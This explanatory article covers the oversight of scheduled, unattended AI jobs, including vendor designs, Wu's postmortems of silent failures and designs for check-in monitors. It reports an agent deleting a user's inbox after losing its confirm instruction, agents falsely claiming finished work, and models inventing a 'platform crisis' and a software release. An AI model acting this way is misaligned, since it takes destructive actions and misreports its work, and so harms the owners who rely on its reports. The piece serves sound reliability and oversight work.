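# Overseeing AI workflows that run on a schedule: reports, monitoring and notifications with no one present

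## What is a recurring AI workflow, and what happens when it runs?

A recurring AI workflow is a job in which a clock or an event starts a language model, which reads some data and produces a report, an alert or an action. A run is one execution of the job, from its start to the arrival of the result. A run is unattended when nobody is watching it or able to approve its steps. This is normal for a job that someone set up last month and that starts while they sleep.

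In January 2025, OpenAI introduced Tasks, which let paying ChatGPT users schedule jobs such as an overview of the financial news at market close and get a notice by email or phone (Fortune, 2025). By autumn 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had their own versions, as did OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. The jobs have also moved from reminders to work with consequences, such as sorting bug reports, checking a new software release or restarting a server.

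At 07:00 each day, a small software company might have a model count the open urgent tickets in its support database, write a short digest and post it to the team's channel. If the count is above ten, the model also pages the engineer on call.

### From trigger to run record

A clock triggers this workflow. Anthropic's cloud scheduled tasks can also start in response to an event, such as a change to a code repository, or a call from outside software, such as a monitoring tool that has detected too many errors. Anthropic accepts schedules in the notation of cron, the standard Unix scheduler, and interprets the hours in UTC unless the owner names a time zone. An engineer in Berlin who enters 7 as the hour without naming a time zone therefore gets the digest at 9 in summer. Anthropic also warns that a run set exactly on the hour can start several minutes late, and suggests a time like 9:07 instead.

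The trigger starts the harness, which is the ordinary code around the model. The harness opens a session, passes in the saved instructions (the prompt) and connects the tools that the job may use. No model is running until then, so a model cannot report that its own run never started. OpenClaw's *How automations work* says that the scheduler runs outside the model, in a background process called the Gateway, and that no schedule fires unless the Gateway is up.

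The model and the harness then work in a loop. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request such as a query to the ticket database. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model produces either another call or a final answer. When the ticket job has to page the engineer, it needs at least three calls: one to read the tickets, one to post the digest and one to send the page.

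The harness may run checks before sending anything out, and OpenClaw documents several. If the model's first result is only an interim remark such as "on it", the harness prompts it once more for the actual result. A run does not count as a success if the system refused to execute a command. If an isolated job has no time limit of its own, a watchdog stops it after 60 minutes. These checks cover only the mechanics of a run, so a digest with a wrong number would still pass them.

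Delivering the result is a separate step that can fail on its own, for instance because a login to the chat service has expired. Since the release that OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describes, the product's history has recorded separately whether the job ran, whether its result arrived, and whether the whole request is complete. A job can run without error and still count as failed because nobody received the result.

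Each run leaves behind a record. A full record contains the trigger, inputs, model version, tool calls, output, checks and delivery. Products differ a good deal in how much of this they keep and how easily an owner can find it.

### How this differs from a scheduled script

Companies have scheduled jobs with cron for decades, and a script could do most of the ticket job. It would run a fixed query for tickets marked "open" and "urgent", count the rows and compare the count with ten. The same data would always give the same count. If the database didn't respond, a properly written script would stop with an error code.

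A model gets an instruction in English and works out again each morning how to follow it. On Monday it might filter on the priority field. On Tuesday it might also include tickets whose customers typed "URGENT" in the subject line, and on Wednesday it might fetch the first fifty tickets and count only those. All three digests would look sensible, but each would report a different quantity.

Microsoft presents the flexibility as the selling point. Its *Scheduled Tasks*, the documentation for a feature of its Azure SRE Agent, states, "This isn't a cron job running a script." (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services up.) Its examples are error rates that have risen 15% in a day without reaching any alert threshold, and storage that will hit its quota in three days at the current rate. Elsewhere, Microsoft says the same symptom might lead to a restart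 in one case and to extra capacity in another. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they are plausible for open questions such as whether anything looks odd this morning, but much less so for counting tickets.

A workflow can combine fixed scripts with a model. OpenClaw's scheduler runs both fixed commands and model-driven jobs. A command runs without a model, and OpenClaw records exit code zero in the history as "ok" and any other code as an error. A short script can also do a check, then start the model and give it the result. In the ticket job, a script would supply the number and the model would write only the wording. This is probably the better design, but the script would keep counting the "urgent" field long after the support team had stopped filling it in.

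### What can happen at 07:00

Suppose that fourteen urgent tickets are open. There are five possible outcomes.

- Right: the digest gives fourteen, and the engineer gets a page.
- Wrong: the digest gives four, in the same format and the same confident prose, and nobody gets a page.
- Empty: the run finishes but produces no digest, or one with nothing in it.
- Late: the digest arrives at 09:40, after the meeting that needed it.
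- Never ran: no model started.

The last two often have ordinary causes. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, a schedule will not run if the user has reached a usage limit or already has 15 tasks going, and heavy traffic can delay it. Anthropic's tasks skip runs while the owner's GitHub connection is missing or expired.

At 07:05 the team can see whether a message has arrived, but not much else. A message doesn't show whether the run was right or wrong. If there is no message, the run may be late, may never have started, or may have been empty and posted nothing. If the designer has also told the model to stay quiet when there is nothing to report, the run may have worked correctly and found nothing.

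### Three current designs

Anthropic launched its cloud scheduled tasks in April 2026 under the name "routines". A routine consists of a prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connectors, which are links to outside services such as Slack. It runs on Anthropic's servers, so the owner's laptop can be shut. One sample routine in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) takes the top bug from a team's tracker at 2 a.m., attempts a fix and leaves a draft for review. Each run normally opens a new session, which the owner can later read in full.

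The list of past runs doesn't reliably show whether a run did its job. It labels failed runs "Error" and cancelled runs "Cancelled", and leaves successful runs unlabelled. But a run counts as successful if the session ends without Claude Code, the program that runs it, reporting a failure. If the connector to the ticket database were missing one morning and the model wrote that it could not find the tickets, the run would still have no label, and the explanation would be in the transcript. Claude can check the run's log for tool errors and refused permissions, but the owner has to suspect a problem first and ask at the command line why last night's run did nothing.

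The way actions are approved during a run has changed within months. Anthropic's older *Automate work with routines* described runs with no approval prompts. Now a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions, normally stands in for the absent person. After repeated blocks, the run stops and waits for an answer.

In Microsoft's SRE Agent, the owner describes a check in plain language, such as reporting any application with restarts in the last 24 hours, memory use above 80% or an error rate above 1%. Each run creates a conversation thread with the plan, the queries and a summary, and the agent can send its findings to Microsoft Teams, a ticket or an email. The owner also chooses a grade of model for each task. Microsoft recommends the cheapest grade for simple polling and frequent checks but lists "reduced accuracy" as a drawback, so the jobs that run most often may well use the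 weakest model.

Scheduled tasks there default to what Microsoft calls Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts first and reports afterwards. The alternative, Review mode, shows a person Approve and Deny buttons, but only for changes to Azure infrastructure. A post to Teams goes ahead in either mode unless the owner adds separate controls, so an incorrect ticket digest would reach the channel even in Review mode.

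OpenClaw's best-known recurring job is the "heartbeat", a timed turn in which the agent looks for things to do. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a design in which the harness started this turn every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The harness told the model to follow a short checklist and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The harness then discarded that reply, so the user saw nothing. The chat history also hid the exchange, although the underlying transcript could keep it.

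Real alerts could go undelivered for two reasons. The default delivery target was "none", so no alert went to an outside channel until the owner chose a destination. The harness also discarded any reply that began or ended with HEARTBEAT_OK if the remaining text was 300 characters or fewer. OpenClaw instructed the model to leave the token out of alerts, but if the model added it to a one-line warning anyway, the harness would have discarded the warning.

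OpenClaw has since rebuilt this, and under its *Heartbeat migration*, wake-ups are ordinary scheduled jobs. A new installation gets one, "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes and sends its alerts to the owner's direct messages. The quiet reply is now NO_REPLY. It still posts nothing to the chat, but the run history records why a message did not go out, and a run can also log a result worth keeping without sending anything. Someone who never opens the history will notice no change. Two quiet days cover 96 scheduled wake-ups, and that person can't tell whether the model found nothing, read the wrong calendar every time, or never started because the machine was off.

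OpenAI and Google make similar choices. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, tasks can now start at a set time or in response to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, and results come with a push notification, an email or both. Monitoring tasks notify the user only when there is a relevant update. OpenAI also says that a completed run can use up a plan's allowance without posting anything, so the used allowance may be the only visible sign that the task ran. Google's agent, Gemini Spark, starts tasks at set times, on matching emails, or on news about a chosen topic, and Google advises against using the monitors for anything time-critical. The results appear in a task thread, beside a panel that lists the steps taken and the files read or changed. According to Android Authority, Gemini's separate, simpler "scheduled actions" deliver results by push notification on a phone or as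 a new response at the top of the chat list.

All of this, apart from the two press reports, comes from the companies' own documentation. That documentation is good evidence of how the products are supposed to behave, but little evidence of how often they behave that way.

### Oversight before, during and after a run

People can supervise a recurring AI workflow at three points. Before a run, they write the instructions, set the permissions and test the workflow. During the run, automatic checks and approval requests can stop a step. Afterward, someone can read the result and audit the record.

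Preparing a scheduled workflow starts with the prompt. Anthropic tells owners that it must be self-contained and spell out what success looks like, because nobody will be there to answer questions. For the ticket job, that means naming the field that defines "urgent" and saying what to post if the count is zero and what to do if the database does not respond. The next step is testing. Google offers a "Run now" button for this. Microsoft suggests keeping triggers in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous only those whose proposals the owner consistently approved. OpenClaw's agent offers to schedule a job that its owner has already requested several times, on the reasoning that the owner knows by then what the output looks like. Once the owner confirms, the agent runs the job once in full view and deletes it if the test fails.

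A workflow that passes its tests can still fail in real use. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) recounts how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety in Meta's superintelligence team, ran an OpenClaw workflow successfully for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction to pause and ask for confirmation, and deleted everything. This is one person's account of one incident, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. Tests can also miss part of a workflow. For example, a test of the ticket job on a day with three urgent tickets never runs the step that pages the engineer.

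Yue was able to stop the deletion because she was awake and close enough to run to her computer. When no one is present, there is little human oversight during a run. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns users that if a schedule runs while they are offline, they may not be able to stop an unintended action. OpenClaw's instructions for an isolated run tell the model to assume that no one can clarify or approve, and to make its last message the finished product rather than a plan or a question. Approval requests don't solve this, because somebody has to answer them. OpenAI's tasks pause when an action needs approval, and Anthropic's can too, so a digest that asks for permission at 07:01 and gets it at 09:40 arrives late.

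Oversight therefore depends mostly on how the owner prepares the workflow and reviews its runs, along with any automatic checks they built in. A job that runs every half hour produces 336 transcripts a week, more than anyone will read. Microsoft sensibly advises owners to check results "periodically" and adjust their prompts, but doesn't specify how often to check or which runs to choose.

How much a later review can achieve also depends on what the run did. An inflated ticket count in a digest does no harm until somebody acts on it, so a reader who checks the number at 07:10 can still catch the error in time. By the time anyone reviews a page, it has already woken the engineer. An undercount is harder to catch, because if the digest lists four tickets when there are fourteen, the workflow never sends a page it should have sent, and nothing in the channel gives anyone a reason to check.

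## How do these workflows fail without anyone noticing?

A silent failure is one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on, such as a digest that lists four urgent tickets when there are fourteen. In June 2026, Wei Wu published a detailed record of such failures in one system, a personal assistant built on OpenClaw that has run continuously since March. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, papers and web pages, pass them to models from eight providers, and send digests and alerts to the user.

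Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks between April and June. Each has a postmortem, a written account that traces the failure to its root cause. Wu included failures that went on for some time while the system's own indicators stayed green, as well as failures that set off an alarm but gave the reader nothing to act on. Wu concedes that other people might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents belong in the collection.

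All of this happened in a heavily tested system, with 4,286 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) and 827 governance checks (which compare the system with a list of rules it is supposed to obey). Wu reports that these tests and checks kept passing through most of the incidents. But the collection leaves out failures that a test caught in time, so it can't show how many the tests prevented. Wu also added checks after each incident, so there were probably far fewer than 827 when the early failures happened.

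### Five kinds of mechanism

Wu sorts the incidents by how the failure stayed hidden, whichever part of the software it began in.

| Class | What goes wrong | An example from the system |
|---|---|---|
| A. Environment and platform quirks | Code that works on the developer's machine behaves differently where the job really runs | A quirk of this kind stopped the program that was meant to watch the others |
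| B. Mismatched assumptions | Two pieces of code disagree about the form of the data that passes between them | A model left out one line of its answer, and users got messages with a separator string as the title |
| C. Swallowed and diluted errors | The software reports an error, but the report disappears or loses its content on the way | An evening digest failed twice with a message that didn't mention the cause |
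| D. Fabrication | The failure comes out as believable false content | A digest described an industry crisis that did not exist |
| E. Omissions and blind spots | The code is right, but someone skipped a step, or the diagnostic tool is itself broken | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

Class E is the largest, with eight incidents, and class D has four. Classes A, B and C share the other ten, if Wu counted each incident once. So most of these failures would be familiar to anyone who has maintained scheduled scripts, and they remain possible when a team replaces a script with a model, which also adds some new ones.

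Wu also divides nearly every incident into three layers. The trigger is the outside event that starts it, such as the line the model left out. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the damage. In the case of the odd titles, this was a parser that identified each field by position, so one missing line moved every later field up by one. The concealer is whatever keeps people from seeing the problem, such as a status file that always records "ok" or a filter that mutes messages at night.

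In one incident, an automated tool amplified a mistake and error handling concealed it. The tool inserted a new line into eight job scripts but left out a second line that the first one needed, so all eight scripts hit an error at that point. A guard in each script caught the error and, as designed, carried on without the new validation step, and every test passed. Wu had already fixed the same mistake in one script two days earlier.

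Wu therefore advises spending less effort on triggers. New triggers, such as a malformed character or a change in a provider's service, will always appear, whereas the amplifiers and concealers are part of the system's own design and limited in number. According to Wu, every failure that recurred did so after a repair that fixed only the trigger.

### How a malformed character became a "platform crisis"

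One of Wu's jobs, called "dream", runs at night and looks for connections among about 290 notes. First, a model extracts the points worth keeping, which Wu calls signals. Then a model reads all the signals together and writes a digest of their common themes.

One night, the text that the system had scraped contained a broken character, half of a two-part Unicode code that has no meaning on its own. The function that writes requests to the model in JSON, a standard data format, failed at this character with an error. The system sent the incomplete request anyway. The adapter, which passes requests to the model provider, rejected it with code 400, the usual web code for a malformed request.

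At this point the job had failed in an ordinary way, and a log entry would have been enough. The failure turned into a false report because the logging function in the first step wrote its diagnostics to standard output, the stream Unix programs use for results, instead of standard error, the stream for diagnostic messages. The script that called this step used command substitution, a shell feature that treats whatever a program writes to standard output as its result. So the script filled its cache with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" where the signals from the notes should have been.

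The second model therefore received a set of error messages and an instruction to find themes in them. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to a site where developers share AI models. According to Wu, trouble at a platform is the most probable story for a language model to build around the vocabulary of error codes. The system then sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

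The failure came from the combination of components, which nobody had designed, and it is hard to blame on any one of them. An adapter should reject a malformed request, a logging function should record errors, and command substitution captures standard output by definition. The model found a theme because the prompt asked for one. The logging function is a partial exception, since its design was wrong for the script that called it, but even it would have passed a test in isolation, as would every other part. The only test likely to catch the problem is one that puts a broken character in at the start and has somebody read the digest at the end.

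Wu made four repairs. The system now cleans broken characters out of scraped text and has a rule for handling encoding errors, and the prompts warn the model against inventing facts. The fourth repair, which Wu considers the most important, was to send the diagnostics to standard error (`>&2` in a shell script). Command substitution doesn't capture standard error, so the second model never sees the messages.

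Redirecting error messages doesn't fix the broken character, so the request would still fail and that night's digest would be missing some notes, perhaps without anyone noticing. But an incomplete digest is a much smaller problem than an invented crisis. Redirection also covers far more cases than cleaning the text, because it keeps error messages out of the data whether the cause is a bad character, a used-up allowance or a provider outage.

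### An error without its cause, and a failure recorded as a success

The evening digest failed two days in a row, and this time someone received a message. It read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", the standard code for when a server gets an invalid response from another server behind it.

The cause was a used-up allowance. After repeated errors, the system had switched from its main model provider to a fallback with a free daily allowance, and the daytime jobs had used it all by evening. The fallback provider's reply included this explanation, but the adapter wrapped the reply in a general 502 error. The proxy, the next program in line, never read the body of that error, and the client that had made the request cut the rest down to the error code and its standard phrase.

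Each of these three hops is ordinary programming practice, but together they removed everything useful from the error message. Someone who gets a 502 will probably suspect an outage and wait for it to pass, but waiting until the next evening doesn't help if the daytime jobs use up the allowance again. The digest's own code was also fine, so anyone who examined only the failed job would have missed the cause. Wu adds that the next recipient of an error in such a system is often another model. The "dream" job made its crisis out of the same kind of material as an error message stripped of its cause.

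The weekly review's failure was harder to notice. When its call to the model failed, the job fell back on a simple filter that picked lines out of the source text. The filter returned leftover section headings, and the job delivered them as the review. It also wrote "llm": true into its status file, as it did after every run, whether or not a model had contributed anything. Six separate faults in the same place each made the others harder to see, and the result looked plausible enough that casual reading didn't reveal the problem for weeks.

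A monitor that relied on the status file would have counted all those weeks as successes. Anthropic's list of past runs has the same weakness.

### From gray failure to fail-plausible

Cloud services have long had failures that their monitoring misses. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem using incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In its model, an observer inside the system judges whether the system is healthy, and "apps", which can be other programs or people, use the system from outside. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy.

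In one example, some virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent, had lost their network connection. The monitor still received regular signals that they were running, because those signals came through a separate program on the host computer that didn't use that connection. The monitor therefore showed the machines as healthy although customers couldn't use them, and no repair began until a customer complained.

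Wu calls failures like the fabricated crisis "fail-plausible", meaning that the model turns an internal error into fluent, believable, false output. Wu presents this as an escalation of gray failure. Huang and colleagues distinguish four cases by whether the observer and the app each detect a problem. If neither does, they conclude that there is no failure, or at most a minor hidden fault that the system is coping with. Their scheme would count the system as healthy on the night of the "platform crisis", because the monitoring was green and the user had a well-written digest to read. In a gray failure, the victim knows that something is wrong and can report it, but the reader of a fail-plausible digest has no reason to complain until something in the text seems odd.

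Many gray failures also get noticed eventually because they get worse. Huang and colleagues give the example of a memory leak, where a program gradually takes up more memory until the machine stops and even a crude monitor can detect the problem. A weekly review made of leftover headings doesn't build up to an obvious failure like this, so it can keep arriving for as long as nobody reads it closely.

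The proposed remedy is for the observer to measure something closer to what users experience, for example by sending test traffic between servers. This suits a network, whose users mostly care about speed and connection. Readers of a digest need the text to be true, which is much harder to measure from outside.

Wu calls fabrication unique to systems with language models and the most dangerous of the five classes. The claim about danger is reasonable, but the incidents in this class vary more than its name suggests. In the weekly review, the false content came from a line filter and a fixed status value, so an ordinary script could have produced it too. In another of the four incidents, the model had no error to transform. The evening digest's prompt included a list of papers relevant to the user's project. The model inferred that the project "must have shipped" and announced a public release,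 with an invented source label and a version number that existed only in the project's internal change log. All the input was true, but the prompt didn't include an explanation of what the list was for.

In the remaining case, an automatic alert ended up in a chat's history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model responded with instructions for changing a security setting on the computer. In all four incidents, a step received input it wasn't designed for, and the output still had its usual form. That pattern is probably more useful to a designer than whether a model invented the content.

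### How long the silences lasted

Wu gives a range of 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour case involved the OpenClaw "heartbeat". After dealing with an alert, the model wrote some "task complete" notes into a file in its workspace and named the file HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw reserves that name for a control file. Once the file had content, the rule about quiet replies took effect in ordinary chat too, so the model answered each message with HEARTBEAT_OK and the harness discarded it. For 13 hours, the user's messages therefore got replies with nothing in them. Anyone who wrote to the assistant could see that something was wrong, which may be why this silence was so short. (Wu also describes a nine-hour outage during which three alarms failed, so 13 hours doesn't seem to be the true minimum.)

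The 60-day case was a backup to an external drive. macOS blocked it because, by default, programs started by the cron scheduler don't get full disk access. Over several weeks, Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including file ownership, the drive's format and a loose connection. The same restriction was blocking the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty output, which Wu's system recorded as normal. The macOS audit log finally showed the cause.

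This history shows that for at least part of the longest period, 60 days, Wu knew the backup wasn't working but didn't know why. Wu refers elsewhere to a "60-day investigation", which also implies knowing about the failure. The evening digest is a similar case. Both fit Wu's definition, because the person had no signal to act on, but their consequences differ from those of an unnoticed failure. An owner who knows that the backup is broken can copy the important files by hand, while one who doesn't know may find out on the day the computer dies. The range of 13 hours to 60 days therefore combines time spent unaware of a failure with time spent not knowing its cause, so it doesn't measure how long a false report goes undetected.

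Wu finds that how long a failure went unnoticed had little to do with the complexity of the code. The next test or run exposed ordinary bugs in the code. The failures that lasted for weeks were in places that no test reached, such as operating-system permissions, job installation steps, and programs that monitor other programs. Wu also estimates that silent failures took ten to a hundred times longer to detect than to repair. The pattern makes sense, but Wu worked it out afterwards from 22 cases, and nobody has yet tested it on new ones.

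### Who noticed

According to Wu, a person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures, while unit tests found almost none. The remarks that led to a discovery were very simple, such as "this digest looks shallow" or a complaint that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Other failures were found when code that had passed on the development machine ran on the real one, or by the system's checks on itself, which later included a model that reviewed the previous day's output.

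The 70% looks more precise than it is. It would correspond to about 15 of the 22 incidents, but Wu labels the shares "qualitative" and describes the other channels only as "high" or "rising", with no numbers. The selection rule also favours human discovery, because Wu collected failures during which the indicators stayed green, and a failure that the machines don't report mostly has to be found by a person. Wu makes this point about how poorly the unit tests did, but it also applies to the high share found by readers.

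Wu built the assistant, knew what each digest ought to contain, and set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no coding allowed. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Someone who only glances at the summaries would presumably find fewer failures and take longer to find them.

### How far one system's record carries

The study covers one system on one operating system over eight weeks, and Wu explicitly does not claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. The people who ran the system also classified the incidents, and no independent coder checked their classifications. Wu reconstructed two of the early incidents after the fact.

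The other operator was Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which worked as an engineer on the system and helped write the postmortems and draft the paper. Its involvement matters because a postmortem explains what caused a failure, and language models are very good at writing causal explanations that read well, as the "platform crisis" showed. Wu has published all 22 postmortems and the code, so outsiders can check the dates and the test counts. They will find it harder to check whether the stated mechanism was the real one, or whether Wu and Claude stopped looking once they had an explanation that fitted.

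The collection also contains only failures that somebody eventually found. It leaves out any that were still unnoticed in June, so the longest unnoticed failure may have lasted well over 60 days. This gap probably affects some classes of failure more than others. People notice a missing digest, or one with only headings, fairly easily. A believable wrong number is much harder to notice, and such errors could be common in the system without appearing among the four fabrications.

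The study does establish that these mechanisms exist and that all of them can occur in a system that passes thousands of tests. Wu also audited the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them.

Research suggests that plausible failure also occurs in other systems. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani studied 9,876 recorded attempts at simulated customer-service tasks by models from eight families. The simulation keeps its own record of what changed, so Advani could check an agent's claim that it had finished against what had happened. In 45–48% of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have completed something that it had not, which Advani calls false success. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer also operates part of the system.

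These figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a run goes wrong. The agents also had a simulated customer to talk to, which a scheduled job normally lacks. Still, unlike Wu's study, Advani's has a large number of cases and an independent check on the classification. Human annotators agreed with its categories in 91.5% of cases. The gap between 3% and 48% is also a good reason not to apply a rate from one kind of job to another. A second party who acts on the system may make a false claim harder to sustain, but the three domains differ in other ways too.

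In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat tested an agent system called CMBAgent on eighteen astrophysics tasks. When the system had one attempt at a task and was given relevant background material, it failed mainly by writing valid code that ran without an error but produced a believable, inaccurate result. This is similar to the miscounted tickets. No component breaks and there is no error message to lose or misread, so repairs like Wu's redirection would have nothing to act on.

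### Apple's summaries of the news

A mass-market product has publicly failed in much the same way. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, condenses stacks of notifications into short summaries. It runs whenever notifications come in, and nobody approves the summaries before they appear on the screen.

In December 2024, the week Apple's AI summaries of news alerts launched in the UK, the BBC complained to Apple about one of them. Readers had seen, under the BBC's name, a false report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. In January, the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* reported two more errors within hours of each other. One was a summary saying that Littler had won the world darts championship, sent before he had played the final. The other, shown to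 some users, was that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The Littler summary came from a true BBC story about his win in the semi-final.

The people who noticed the errors were outside Apple. The BBC complained about summaries of its own stories, and journalists and others on social media found errors in summaries of Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, called on Apple to withdraw the feature. Users could report a bad summary, as MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) noted, but the public record doesn't show whether those reports influenced Apple.

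Apple was slow to act even after it heard about the problem. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond to the December complaint until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this wasn't enough. Later in January, Apple switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with the test version of iOS 18.3. Summaries for other apps stayed on, now in italics. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) showed that Apple also added a warning to the settings screen that the feature was in beta and could make errors.

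Apple brought the suspended news summaries back in iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* describes a red warning and a footer that identifies the text as a summary by Apple Intelligence. SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26* quotes the warning as "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headline. Verify Information." In the current version, iOS 27, users choose which notifications the phone summarizes, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* mentions no exception for news.

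The labels clearly changed, but it is much less certain that the summaries became more accurate. The writer at 9to5Mac had seen no new reports of trouble in the first month, which is some evidence of improvement because the BBC had found an error soon after the UK launch. But *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), AI Forensics' outside audit of the model behind the summaries, found that the model still added things that were not in the source text. In 900 test texts that left a social detail open, the summary invented an association 15% of the time. The auditors wrote these texts to be ambiguous, so the figure can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary news, and Apple may have changed the model since February.

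The news summaries weren't strictly fail-plausible, because nothing in the reports suggests that an internal error came first. The model compressed a true story into a false one. Detection also depended heavily on the audience. Many people received the summaries, the original article was a tap away, and the BBC knew what it had published. A private morning report usually has only one reader, who set it up to avoid going through the data.

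## How is a missed run or a dead monitor noticed?

An empty channel at 07:20 can mean that the run failed or, if the owner told the model to post nothing when there are no urgent tickets, that it succeeded. If the team has a monitor that warns them about missing digests, getting no warning is reassuring only if the monitor is working.

The run history can sometimes show whether a run was missed. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run locally on the owner's computer through a desktop app, and their history lists skipped runs along with completed ones. Hovering over a skipped run shows the reason: the computer was asleep, the previous run was still going, or other tasks were already running. But the history only helps someone who already suspects a problem. The alternative is to have every successful run send a signal and to treat a missing signal as an alarm.

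### The check-in signal

A check-in signal is a message that a run sends to an outside monitor when its work is done. If the message is late, the monitor raises an alarm. For the ticket digest, the steps are:

1. The monitor runs on a different machine from the job. It stores one entry for the digest: a check-in every day, due by 07:20 Berlin time.
2. At 07:00 the scheduler starts the harness, and the harness starts the model.
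3. The model counts the tickets, writes the digest and posts it.
4. The harness reads the channel back and confirms that it contains a message from this run, with today's date and a ticket count in it.
5. The harness sends the monitor the job's name and the date that the run was for.
6. At 07:20 the monitor looks for that message. If it isn't there, the monitor sends a text to the engineer's phone.

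The main advantage of an alarm for missed check-ins is that nobody has to list the ways the job might fail. An expired login, a used-up allowance and a dead laptop all lead to the same missing check-in. So does a schedule in the wrong time zone, so the Berlin engineer whose digest is due at 9 would find out on the first morning. The drawback is that the alarm doesn't include a cause, so it should at least give the time of the last good check-in and a link to the run record.

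The harness should send the signal, because a model's statement that it has finished is poor evidence. Advani's simulations produced false reports of success.

A signal sent at the start of the job takes one line of code, but it shows only that the scheduler started the job. Anthropic's desktop runs, for example, can stall on a permission prompt, and some tools require permission on every call, with no way to approve them in advance. A run that uses one of these tools will start normally and then stall every time. A start signal is still useful as an addition, because it distinguishes a job that hung from one that never began.

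A run that ends without an error is only weak evidence that the work was done. Anthropic's cloud tasks, for example, can count a run as successful even when a blocked network request kept it from doing its work. When outside software starts one of these tasks, the success code it receives is even weaker evidence, because the code is returned as soon as the session exists, before the work is finished.

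Jobs that normally have nothing to report need check-ins most. A job that runs every half hour can check in with the monitor 48 times a day without messaging its owner. As long as the monitor is working, a day without messages then means that the runs took place.

The scheduler and the monitor both need to run outside the agent. In *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, Anderson (2026) describes AI coding agents on an open-source project that relied on timers built into their own tools to keep running. The timers stopped without warning, and sessions were interrupted by permission prompts or ended by usage limits. Anderson would wake up to find that every agent had been idle for hours.

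Anderson then built Hive, which leaves scheduling and restarts to ordinary Linux programs. Every 20 minutes, one of these programs checks the age of a file that should keep changing while an agent is alive. If the file is stale, the program kills the agent and restarts it. After a set number of failed restarts, it stops trying and pages a person. Anderson reports that this eliminated the old failures, but the evidence is one week of use on Anderson's own project. A fresh file is also a weaker signal than a check-in after verified work, because an agent that is repeating steps without making progress might still update its file.

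### Choosing the deadline

Suppose the digest runs took between 4 and 11 minutes over the past month. A run that starts on time at 07:00 finishes by 07:11. But runs often start late. Cloud tasks set exactly on the hour can be delayed, and Anthropic's desktop tasks add a delay of a few minutes to spread out traffic. Allowing five minutes for a late start gives 07:16, and four more for an unusually slow morning gives 07:20.

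A deadline of 07:12 would set off a false alarm whenever a slow run also started late. If that happened once in 50 runs, a daily job would produce about seven false alarms a year, which most people could tolerate. A job that runs every half hour would produce almost one a day, and its owner would soon stop reading them. So a job that runs often needs a longer margin than a daily job with the same risk per run.

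A deadline of 09:00 would cause hardly any false alarms, but a real alarm would come 100 minutes later than with a deadline of 07:20. That delay is acceptable if the digest is for a meeting at 09:30 and someone can count the tickets by hand in ten minutes. The earlier deadline is justified because the job also pages the on-call engineer when more than ten urgent tickets are open, and customers would be waiting throughout the delay.

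The 11-minute figure comes from only about 30 runs, too few to give a good estimate of how long the slowest run in 50 will take. Runs will probably also get longer as the number of tickets grows. Someone should therefore compare the deadline with recent run times every few months. An earliest check-in time may be useful too. If a job that has never taken less than four minutes checks in after twenty seconds, it probably didn't read the tickets.

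### Missed, late and repeated runs

A scheduler can skip a missed run or start it late. When Anthropic's desktop app opens or the computer wakes, the app checks whether each task missed any runs in the last seven days. If a task did, the app starts one catch-up run for the most recent missed time and skips any earlier ones. A daily task that missed six days therefore runs once.

One catch-up run is enough for the ticket digest, because nobody needs last Thursday's count of open tickets. But if a job reviews the past 24 hours of error logs, one catch-up run would leave five of the six days unread, and the report would still look normal. The harness can prevent this by storing how far into the logs the last verified run got and starting the next run from there.

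A late run can also do something unsuited to the time of day. Anthropic warns that a task set for 9am might run at 11pm if the computer was asleep all day. The ticket job would then post its "morning" digest at night and, with more than ten tickets open, wake the engineer. Anthropic suggests writing a condition into the prompt, such as an instruction to skip the work after 5pm and post a summary of what the task missed. That relies on the model to check the time and follow the rule. The condition is safer in the harness, which can compare the scheduled time with the actual time in one line of code.

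The check-in should include the date the run was for. Otherwise, a catch-up run for Tuesday that finishes just after midnight could count as Wednesday's. A catch-up run may also use a different model than usual. If a task relies on the organisation's default model, a run that starts as the app opens can use the default for the owner's account instead.

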